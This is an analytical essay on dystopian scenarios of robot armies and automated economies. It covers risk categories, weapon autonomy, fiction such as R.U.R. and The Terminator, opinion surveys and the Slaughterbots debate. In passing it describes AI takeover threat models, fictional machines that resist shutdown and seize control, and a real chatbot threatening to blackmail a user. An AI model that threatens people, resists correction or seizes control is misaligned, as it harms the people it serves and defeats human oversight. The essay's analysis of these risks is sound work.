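# Robot armies and robot economies: the dystopian scenarios, the arguments for them and the evidence that would tell them apart

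## What the scenarios claim and the terms needed to read them

Robot armies and robot economies are imagined futures in which machines do most of the fighting, or most of the work, that people do today. Novelists, film-makers, economists, AI forecasters and arms-control campaigners have described such futures, and in the dystopian versions people lose their lives, their income or their say in government. A scenario here is a story of how events could unfold. It is meant to show a mechanism and is not necessarily a prediction.

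Popular discussion conflates the claim that machines could come to do most of the fighting with the claim that they could come to do most of the mining, building, transport and repair that an economy depends on. Either could come true without the other. A poor country can import armed drones without owning any automated factories, and a rich one could automate its factories while keeping an army of human soldiers.

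The claim about fighting has the more visible evidence behind it. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That estimate includes strikes that people direct from a distance, so it is a much better measure of how far drones have displaced tanks and artillery than of how far they have displaced human decisions. The same report covers the 30 September 2026 announcement of a US Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives 1 October 2027 as the deadline for its initial operational capability, and Congress has still to authorise the command.

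The argument over production is more about the future. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated when machines might run the whole chain from the mine to the computer chip. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs, while a person carries the parts over or mends the robot when it breaks. People would then remain indispensable even though machines did most of the producing.

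Neither claim is dystopian by itself. Machines that fight in place of soldiers could save soldiers' lives, and the US government has argued that automated targeting can spare civilians too. Machines that produce nearly everything could make everyone rich. The dystopian scenarios add one or more of four further outcomes. People may lose control of the machines and be unable to correct them or switch them off. A few people may keep control of the machines and use them against everyone else. Most people may lose their income, if wages collapse and they own no machines. Or humanity may die out. These outcomes can occur separately, and preventing one can make another more likely. For example, a robot force that always obeys its owner removes the risk of losing control but increases the risk of concentrated power.

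### Three sources of harm

In a misuse scenario, the machines work correctly and obey someone who wants to do something terrible, such as a general who orders a robot force to arrest the parliament.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", which nobody had designed it to do. The report leaves open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes misalignment from "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended although there is nothing wrong with its goals. A weapon that mistakes an ice-cream van for a rocket launcher has malfunctioned in this sense.

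The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that misalignment can mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. The general's obedient robots are misaligned if society's intentions count. It is more useful to count only the intentions of developers and users, and so treat his case as misuse, because training the robots better would not stop him.

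The remaining source of harm is competition that nobody controls. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts had looked too much for a culprit or a fault and too little at the situation in which people were choosing. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on a prominent interpretation this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could do damage even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

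Zwetsloot and Dafoe also tell the sources apart by asking what change would have prevented the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives or removing his access could have prevented misuse, and a more careful engineer could have prevented an accident. When the source is competition, replacing any single person or government leaves the danger about the same, because the next one faces the same pressure. Later lists keep roughly this division. The International AI Safety Report, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises it, lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts effects on the labour market as systemic risks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common categories.

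The labels overlap in practice. If a company releases a badly tested system because a rival is about to release its own, it has both a misalignment problem and a competition problem, and a scenario can depend on both.

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over the world's decisive resources against human wishes. For example, AI systems might run a country's power stations, factories and armed drones, and lock out the officials who try to shut them down. Most discussion of "loss of control" is about takeover by capable, misaligned systems, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, but people can lose control in other ways. They might hand it over one reasonable step at a time, in which case it would be hard to say whether the systems gained control against human wishes.

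### Four questions for every scenario

To compare scenarios as different as a coup and a collapse in wages, we need to ask the same questions of each. Who or what directs the machines? How does that person or system get physical power, meaning weapons, factories, energy or land? Why are people unable to stop it? What do people lose?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch and the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, collects ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, and stresses that none of them is inevitable. Two of its stories illustrate these questions. In one, governments direct the machines. The machines gain physical power through ordinary procurement, until fleets of tens of millions of AI-controlled drones guard the borders. Political leaders who want to look tough write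 "red lines" into the software. A border violation then sets off an automatic attack, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the conflict escalates. People fail to stop it because reversing the process is difficult in practice and looks weak to voters, and almost everyone dies.

In the other scenario, robots win legal rights, join the workforce and become the world's main producers and consumers, without a war between states or any plan to kill humanity. Solar panels replace crops on farmland because they earn more. People object, but by then they are a minority of buyers and voters. The robots put down those who turn to violence, and most of the rest starve.

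The loss is the same in both, but the answers to the other three questions have almost nothing in common. Critch and Tsimerman sort their stories by who intends to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or the AI. These categories cover every case, but they put the border war under intentional killing by states, even though no government in the story wanted a world war. For preventing such a war, it is more useful to ask why the leaders could not call off the drones than to ask who intended to kill.

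Many scenarios are least detailed about why people could not stop the robots. The border story gives little detail on why generals who could see their country burning would be unable to ground their own fleet. The economic story relies on one legislature after another granting robots rights, including the vote, and barely addresses what happens if a large country refuses. Both stories need evidence on these points, though the gaps do not refute them.

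### Degrees of human control over weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US military's version of this definition is in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the more popular vocabulary of the "loop".

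With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. According to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of the American company Anduril, its Altius drone worked this way, finding a possible target and leaving the operator to decide whether to strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself and a person can only interrupt it. Anduril has also described the Altius this way in its marketing. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved in the individual attack. Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, circles over an area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy air defences, and dives on a match.

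*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, argues mainly that one drone can fall into two categories, and gives the Altius as an example. The degree of control depends on what the machine can do and on what its owners permit, and owners can change their rules much faster than they can design a new aircraft. An outsider who inspects the hardware may not be able to tell which rules are in force.

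The borders between the categories are also unclear. The Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" class, its nearest match for a human in the loop, covers weapons that attack "specific target groups" chosen by an operator, so a single approval can cover many strikes. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm (many machines that coordinate without a human steering each one) against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one under the original approval.

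"Out of the loop" can mislead in the opposite direction, since it suggests that people have decided nothing. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), points out that Harpy's designers and operators have already settled that hostile radars are lawful targets, built the signal library and fixed how close a match must be. They leave the machine to judge whether a particular object is one of those targets. That task is fairly narrow when the object is a transmitting radar, but it would be much broader if the target were a person in a crowd.

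American policy does not forbid weapons of this kind. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control of the weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do. Competition directly affects the degree of human control because one advantage of autonomy is speed. Sari notes that putting a human back into the cycle before each strike slows the cycle and defeats the military purpose.

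There is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), so two governments that both claim to keep humans in control may well mean different things. A UN expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and put it back that December. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

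### Necessary conditions and indicators

A necessary condition is something that must be true for a scenario to happen, so evidence against it counts against the whole scenario. For example, to kill every human and carry on by themselves, AI systems must first be able to run mines, chip factories and power stations without human help. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves if every human were gone.

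The scenarios differ in how much self-sufficiency they require of AI. The border war requires none, because nobody in that scenario plans for the machines to survive. Takeover requires less than extinction does. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She worries about the point at which thousands or hundreds would be enough, since an AI system might then get by with helpers it had coerced or won over. She also thinks very capable systems might do without robots by inventing small, partly biological machinery that replicates itself. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find some way, but thinks it plausible that the work would take decades. Slow progress in robotics is therefore strong evidence against the robot route and weaker evidence against other routes.

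An indicator is an observable quantity or event that would make a scenario more or less likely. The number of people whose work AI systems depend on would be one if somebody measured it, and Cotra wants it tracked over time. The same observation can support different conclusions, depending on the mechanism a person has in mind. Suppose that specialised machines spread quickly through factories while humanoid robots stay rare. Lee would take this as a sign that people still have an essential role beside the machines. Cotra would give more weight to the fact that machines, whatever their shape, were taking over more steps in producing AI.

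Many indicators track the abilities of AI software, and they have risen quickly. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). At OpenAI, however, more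 than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). None of these figures measures skill with physical objects.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how separate progress in robotics is from progress in AI software. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, in which case gains in software should carry over. Lee describes a wheeled robot he saw delivering lunch to students on a university campus six years earlier. It worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he cannot say exactly why. He suspects maintenance, reliability and thin profit margins, none of which a better language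 model would obviously fix.

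## Robot revolts and self-running factories in fiction

Fiction writers have usually assumed that robots will become reliable and cheap enough to be everywhere, a point Cotra and Lee dispute. This assumption lets writers explore what would happen next, and several mechanisms in the more serious scenarios first appeared in plays, stories and films. A plot sets out events step by step, so readers can check which steps the writer has skipped.

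### R.U.R.: cheap workers who become soldiers

The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote his play about artificial workers in 1920. It opened in Prague early in 1921 and in New York in 1922, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, and its success spread the word "robot" around the world. In the play, a factory on a remote island makes Robots from an artificial substance that behaves like living matter, rather than from metal. They look like people, last about twenty years and cannot have children.

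The English version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) begins with the economics. The price of a Robot has fallen from 10,000 dollars to 150 in the fifteen years before the first act, or about 24 per cent a year. A Robot does the work of two and a half people for three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included. Busman, the business manager of the firm that makes them, says that any factory that doesn't buy Robots will go under. Domin, the general manager, concedes that every worker in the world will be unemployed, but he expects goods to become practically free within ten years, so that nobody will be poor. He does not explain how people without wages will live until then.

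The second act opens ten years later. Workers in America had revolted and smashed the Robots, and people had given the Robots firearms to use against the workers. Governments then used Robots as soldiers in many wars. The newspapers report that Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders. In Madrid, Robot infantry fired on a crowd during a rebellion against the government, killing or wounding 9,000 people.

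Up to this point the Robots have obeyed orders. The robot economy leads directly to the robot army, because Robots cause mass unemployment, unemployment causes unrest, and Robots are also a cheap means of suppressing that unrest. Before the revolt begins, human misuse of Robots has already killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Čapek also explains why nobody stops production. Human births have ceased, and the universities petition for limits because they fear extinction. The shareholders refuse, manufacturers keep ordering, and governments want more Robots for their armies. Busman says that demand, not management, controls output. His excuse is weaker than it sounds, because the firm has a monopoly and a secret formula, so its managers could have ended the trade by closing the factory. The excuse would be much stronger if rival firms also made Robots.

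The characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, has secretly altered a few hundred Robots to make them more like people, and above all more irritable. Domin's wife Helena asked him to, hoping that more human Robots would hate people less. One of the more advanced Robots, Radius, announces that he wants to be master over people. Standing orders require the firm to destroy any Robot that has such an outburst, but Helena gets him an exemption and he goes on to lead the assault on the island. Gall therefore blames his own experiment. Busman works out that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the number of Robots, and says a revolt was bound to happen once they were stronger than human beings. Better testing and a rule without exceptions could have prevented the disaster if Gall is right, but would only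 have delayed it if Busman is.

The Robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* get physical power easily, since they already serve as soldiers, sailors and labourers. They seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. Their manifesto orders them to kill every human, spare the factories and mines, and then go back to work. Čapek doesn't explain how they coordinate. His Robots supposedly have no will of their own, yet they organise across continents before any government reacts, and nobody can tell Domin who started the revolt.

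The managers think they still have leverage, because the Robots cannot make more Robots without the formula. But Helena burnt it that morning, hoping to close the factory. A year later the Robots have mined a billion tons of coal and are running nine million spindles, and they have no room left for what they produce. Eight million of them have died, and the rest will be gone within twenty years unless the two Robots who fall in love in the epilogue can found a new race.

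These Robots can run an economy but cannot replace themselves, so they are not self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. They discover this only after killing the people who knew the formula, so their dependence on those people protects nobody. A lack of self-sufficiency is good evidence against a lasting machine civilisation but weaker evidence against a massacre, since machines might wrongly believe they can survive without people.

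### Machines that never rebel

In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery and predicted that machines would come to rule people without a revolt. He argued that people keep improving their machines because each improvement benefits them, and that they spend more and more of their lives tending them. Eventually, people would stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people. The machines in his account have no desires. Human convenience drives the process, and the machines' only physical means are the people who build, fuel and mend them. Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this had become impossible, the harm was already done. He did not explain how dependence turns into subjection, since a farmer can depend on his plough without being ruled by it. Butler assumed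 that a long run of improvements would give machines enough self-regulation to rule.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) comes closer to explaining how people might give up control. Black humanoid machines arrive in an ordinary town and offer their services. Their inventor built them after a terrible war and ordered them to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They put guarding first, so they forbid driving, carpentry and anything else that might cause an injury. They also operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. At first they gain power commercially rather than by force, because they work better than any competitor and householders sign over their property in return for service. A central brain on a distant planet controls every unit and defends itself against interference, even from the inventor. He had put it beyond human reach because he feared that people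 would turn his machines into weapons, but this also made their misalignment permanent. Williamson says little about politics and doesn't make clear why one government after another lets the machines in.

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories built to supply people during a war keep running after it ends. They have their own mines, ore carriers and delivery trucks, and they use up raw materials that the survivors need to rebuild their own economy. The factories are following a production order that nobody can cancel. The survivors trick them into fighting one another over a scarce metal, but then discover that one factory is scattering capsules of tiny machines that assemble themselves into new factories. Dick does not explain how a damaged factory could develop these capsules without engineers, and he is vague about why the builders provided no reliable way to stop production.

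### Weapons that outgrow their orders

Dick's earlier story "Second Variety" (1953) has self-running factories that make weapons. After a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, the American side builds small bladed robots that kill any living thing not wearing a protective tab. The surface is too dangerous for people, so automatic plants underground build the robots, repair them and design new ones. The plants soon produce imitations of a wounded soldier and of a boy with a teddy bear, which talk their way into bunkers and kill the troops of both sides. An order to kill and the freedom to improve the design are enough to cause this, even if the robots hate no one. The story leaves unexplained how a ruined country supplies the metal, electronics and power.

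In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the US military puts its defences under a computer network called Skynet, which decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. It then hunts the survivors with machines built in automated factories. Skynet's control of the missiles is believable because people gave it that control. The factories are less believable, because a nuclear war would, within hours, wreck the power stations, mines and chip plants they depend on and kill the people who keep them running.

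### What drama requires

An audience needs an enemy it can see and a war that people could win. Čapek therefore gives the revolt in *R.U.R.* a named leader. In *The Terminator*, Cameron has a computer network send a human-shaped robot back in time, so that a waitress has one opponent she can fight. A system that commanded missiles and factories would have little use for such an assassin, but a takeover that succeeded in an afternoon would leave no characters to follow. These dramatic needs are reasons to discount the battles and the speeches about mastery as predictions.

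The causal ideas in these stories don't depend on their most dramatic elements. Without the time travel and the skeleton, *The Terminator* is about a government that gives a machine command of its weapons and cannot take it back. *R.U.R.* without the revolt is still about employers who replace their workers and rulers who no longer need human soldiers to fire on a crowd. "Autofac" without the battle between factories is about an instruction that stays in force after its purpose has ended. The campaign film *Slaughterbots* has no revolt, since people choose the drones' victims.

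*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) argues that films about superintelligent machines draw attention away from duller military uses of AI and leave out the officials and companies behind those uses. That criticism fits *The Terminator* much better than *R.U.R.*, in which shareholders, customers and war ministries cause most of the trouble. Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to his plot device, and said he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted by Seton Hill University).

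### Whether the stories shape opinion

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents have accused the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation soon after the campaign began in 2013 and published the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. The polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what they thought of letting machines make targeting decisions. The question described the weapons in dry military language for half of the respondents and as "lethal robots" for the other half. A second question used "autonomous weapons" for one half and "killer robots" for the other.

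The wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons under either description, and nearly 40 per cent of the sample strongly opposed them. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that already existed. Her test could have missed a small effect, because with two groups of 500, a difference of less than about six percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. But it does rule out the label as the source of most of the opposition.

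In a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority, Kevin Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before the questions on autonomous weapons, to bring the films to mind, and half answered afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers.

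Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong, though their summary gives no figure for it. People chose for themselves which films to watch, so the link between viewing and opposition could reflect the kind of person who likes science fiction. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because Young and Carpenter deliberately varied the order of the questions, but it rests on a small part of the sample.

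Film images had no more effect than labels in an experiment on AI in general. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Each person read a definition of AI, followed by a sentence about its benefits, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences, or neither. Each also saw the Skynet logo with a Terminator and the film villain Ultron; two friendly household robots; the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri; or no images. The survey then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

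| Comparison | Result in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|
| Hopeful against alarming text | Average support of 2.59 against 2.41, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.17) |
| Either text against no text (2.50) | No significant difference |
| Images alone | No significant effect (p = 0.25) |
| Images combined with text | Significant but small, explaining about 1 per cent of the variation |
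| Most and least favourable combinations | 2.70 for the hopeful text with Alexa and Siri, 2.22 for the alarming text with Skynet and Ultron |

The last comparison, of about half a point, is between the two extremes of sixteen groups with roughly 120 people in each, and choosing the extremes tends to exaggerate a difference. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the film images may have had no clear meaning for people until a sentence supplied one. They also point out that each person saw a single short message and answered immediately, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of years of such messages.

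Other kinds of framing do seem to change opinion on weapons. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), another survey researcher's reply to Carpenter, reported that support rises when a question presents autonomous weapons as more necessary. The two researchers agreed on much of what this showed but disagreed about survey methods. Together, their results suggest that opposition depends more on what people think the alternative is than on the word "robot".

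The campaigners may never have expected the label "killer robots" to change minds. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, published in 2016, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events. In discussing her label test, she wrote that her conversations with them suggested the phrase was mainly a way to interest the media. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she attributed most of the science-fiction framing to journalists and independent bloggers rather than the campaign organisations. She noticed that people on opposite sides used jokes about science fiction to ease tension in arguments.

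Findings from interviews differ from those of the experiments. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed half before the release of ChatGPT and half after it. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with robots and AI, then a very good one, and asked separately what they really expected. Fifty students mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had referred to it. One student said he had never seen *The Terminator* but that it had still influenced him.

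The students imagined bad futures easily and in detail, with uprisings, machine dictatorships and people who were no longer needed. Their good futures were mostly short and vague, and tended to consist of robots doing the housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". Yet most of these students thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and they placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, even though people often judge a vivid story to be more probable than it is. The second group relied less on films and more on their own experience of using AI.

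The experiments and the interviews disagree partly because they can detect different things. An experiment compares people who have just seen a Terminator with people who have not, but nearly everyone in both groups already knows what a Terminator is. If films changed public opinion decades ago, they changed it in both groups, and the comparison would miss it. The interviews can pick up that shared background, but they have no comparison group, and 60 educated young people in one city do not represent the public.

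People in different countries grow up with different stories, so a survey across countries might help show whether those stories shape views of AI weapons. In late 2022 and early 2023, YouGov surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States using questions from Bode and colleagues. Themes from English-language popular culture appeared in all four countries, and India and Japan also had distinct themes. Respondents knew little about AI weapons, viewed them rather negatively and mostly supported regulation. The survey was not designed to find causes, so it cannot show whether the stories produced those views.

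Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it resembles a film, a possibility that the accusation of scaremongering overlooks. A few of their students had become more favourable to AI in reaction to gloomy portrayals on screen. A reader of Carpenter's post raised a similar worry, that the words "killer robots" would make a serious subject sound like a comic book. Her test of the label would have detected a large effect in that direction too, but it found none.

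## Slaughterbots: cheap drones as weapons of mass killing

*Slaughterbots* is a short film about pilotless, toy-sized drones that hunt down and kill particular people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, made it with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. It came out in November 2017, during UN meetings on autonomous weapons, and had more than two million views before Christmas. The film shows a misuse scenario, because the drones do what their users want.

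### The argument from numbers

In Lawfare's summary of the film, a defence contractor develops the drone, and a swarm later flies into the US Senate and kills senators from only one party. Terrorists get hold of the weapon, and mass killings follow around the world. Human pilots could also fly small explosive drones at senators, so the plot alone doesn't show why autonomy would make such killings worse.

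Russell's explanation is that autonomous drones don't each need a pilot, so a few people can launch as many as they can afford. In June 2023 he told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that this could mean tens of thousands of weapons, or conceivably millions, with the lethal effect of a hydrogen bomb. He expected the weapons to spread as small arms do and imagined that they might cost as little as a landmine, about £6 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). An attacker could select victims by ethnicity, sex or age, and would leave no radioactive contamination. Robot tanks worry him much less because a new American tank costs around $9 million and, as he pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city.

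Autonomy reduces the number of people needed for a drone attack. The number of pilots an attack needs is the number of drones divided by the number each pilot can fly before the attack is over. Suppose a pilot can fly four drones, one after another, while a person who only has to launch autonomous drones can manage 500. Both figures are invented for illustration.

| Weapons | Pilots needed at 4 weapons each | Launch staff needed at 500 weapons each |
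|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 2,000 |

A gang could probably find 25 pilots, and Russell himself thinks human pilots would do better than software in a small attack. Twenty people might keep a plot secret, but a conspiracy could hardly train 2,500 pilots without being discovered. An army could find that many. Autonomy therefore matters most to an attacker who has many weapons but few people he can trust.

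The bottom row suggests a limit to the 2018 argument by Russell and three co-authors that a small number of people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of autonomous weapons, which they called "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" (quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, 2018). Two thousand people is not a small number, and somebody also has to buy, store and move a million drones. Money may be an even tighter limit. A million weapons would cost £6 million at the price of a landmine, but £300 million at £300 each, which is nearer to the price of the simple attack drones in Ukraine.

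The death toll also depends on how many of the weapons reach a victim. If half of 10,000 drones each kill one person, 5,000 people die, but if defences cut that share to one in fifty, 200 die. Most of the dispute about the film concerns how many weapons an attacker could obtain and what share of them would reach a victim.

### Scharre's objections and Russell's replies

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attacked the film within weeks. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it effective as propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): that governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments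 cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He rated these from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful".

Russell and his co-authors replied that mass production had already begun. Their example was the Switchblade, an American drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, designed for use against people. It is a good example of a government buying small lethal drones in quantity, but a weaker example of what Scharre doubted, because it has an operator and the US Army did not buy it to massacre civilians. The writer in Lawfare agreed with Russell on the practical question, estimating that the film's drones would not be hard to mass-produce.

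Scharre argues that small drones are fragile. He told Breaking Defense that jamming, high-powered microwaves, nets, interceptor drones and ordinary bullets all work against them, and that people will invest more in countermeasures as the threat grows. Attackers could partly overcome these defences through scale, since one who loses nine drones in ten can send ten times as many. Defences also have to be near the people under attack, and a government that can protect a parliament or an airbase would struggle to protect every school and market.

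On the risk from terrorists, Russell compares autonomous weapons to the AK-47 rifle. He told the Lords that about 100 million AK-47s are in non-government hands, and he expects autonomous weapons to leak on the same scale once factories produce them legally. The comparison may make his case look stronger than it is, because those rifles accumulated over more than seventy years and still work after decades in storage, which a drone's battery and software probably would not.

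Russell doesn't think that Islamic State could have set up a factory to make millions of drones, and he says that a group converting civilian drones a few at a time would gain nothing in particular from autonomy. So both he and Scharre doubt that terrorists could build the film's arsenal themselves. They disagree about whether states will build it, and whether it would then reach people who want to use it on civilians. This also explains their disagreement about a ban. Scharre stressed that terrorists already have access to the basic technology, which no treaty can take back. Russell agrees that nobody can stop the software, so he wants a treaty to stop the mass production.

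Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist at the University of Surrey, said in the university's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* that it was unclear whether small anti-personnel weapons were on a par with weapons of mass destruction, since any weapon can be abused. On the numbers above, the label "weapon of mass destruction" would fit a stockpile of 10,000 such drones much better than a single one.

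### What has happened since 2017

Terrorists have not carried out anything like the film's attacks in the nine years since its release. By 2019 Breaking Defense had listed some early uses of drones, including Islamic State's flying bombs and an attempt to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two explosive drones. Russell sees no advantage in autonomy for small operations like these. The absence of mass killing since then fits Scharre's view of what terrorists can do, but it is poor evidence against Russell's prediction, which was about what happens after factories start selling autonomous weapons in bulk.

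Ukraine and Russia now make small attack drones by the million. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, even though the Russian army jams them, nets its roads and shoots at them. If Scharre expected countermeasures to make small drones a minor threat, he was too optimistic. However, both armies use them mainly as battlefield weapons, and in most cases a person still picks the target.

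The most famous claim of an autonomous attack on people comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo there reported on fighting the year before, when forces allied to the government in Tripoli drove back the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones had hunted retreating soldiers and supply convoys. It listed among the weapons involved the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which it classed as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack after losing contact with its operator. Newspapers around the world then reported that a machine might have killed a person autonomously for the first time.

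The panel showed only that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and described what the drone could supposedly do. It did not document a specific strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or identify anyone killed in one. Wreckage cannot show whether a person was steering the drone, because the debris is the same either way.

Turkey denies that the weapon was ever autonomous. Russell told the Lords that the Turkish ambassador brought a prepared statement to a meeting in Geneva in May 2023 calling the claim a slander. Russell had kept archived copies of the original advertisements, which offered autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition. The advertisements undermine the denial, but arms companies exaggerate, and a 2017 sales claim is not evidence of how anyone used the drone in 2020.

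Ukraine provides much better evidence of how autonomy is spreading, and the change there is more gradual than the film suggested. Many drones now have final-stage guidance, which means that an operator chooses the target or area and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg describes this as common practice by 2026 and gives Ukraine's Saker and Russia's Lancet-E as examples. Both armies have a strong motive to make their drones more autonomous, largely because of jamming, one of the defences on Scharre's list. A drone that can recognise its target by camera can finish the attack after losing its radio link.

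Final-stage guidance adds little support to the scaling argument if someone still has to fly each drone most of the way. The number of drones per operator matters more, and it seems to be rising. Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators, but say that a person will still decide whether to strike. If each operator in the earlier example could handle ten drones at once, the attack with 10,000 drones would need 250 people instead of 2,500, which would make it much easier to carry out even with humans still in control.

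A report by Autonomous Weapons Watch, summarised by Vesti.bg, found that as of August 2026 no weapon in routine operational use ran autonomously all the way from detection to strike. It also found that AI was taking over more of the steps, such as classifying, tracking and ranking targets and planning routes, while people formally remained involved at certain points. The first finding holds only if use of the radar-hunting Harpy is not routine, or if the people who chose its list of radars count as part of the process. For weapons that hunt people, that finding agrees with the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists told the agency of some deployments in conflict zones, but there has been no widespread rollout.

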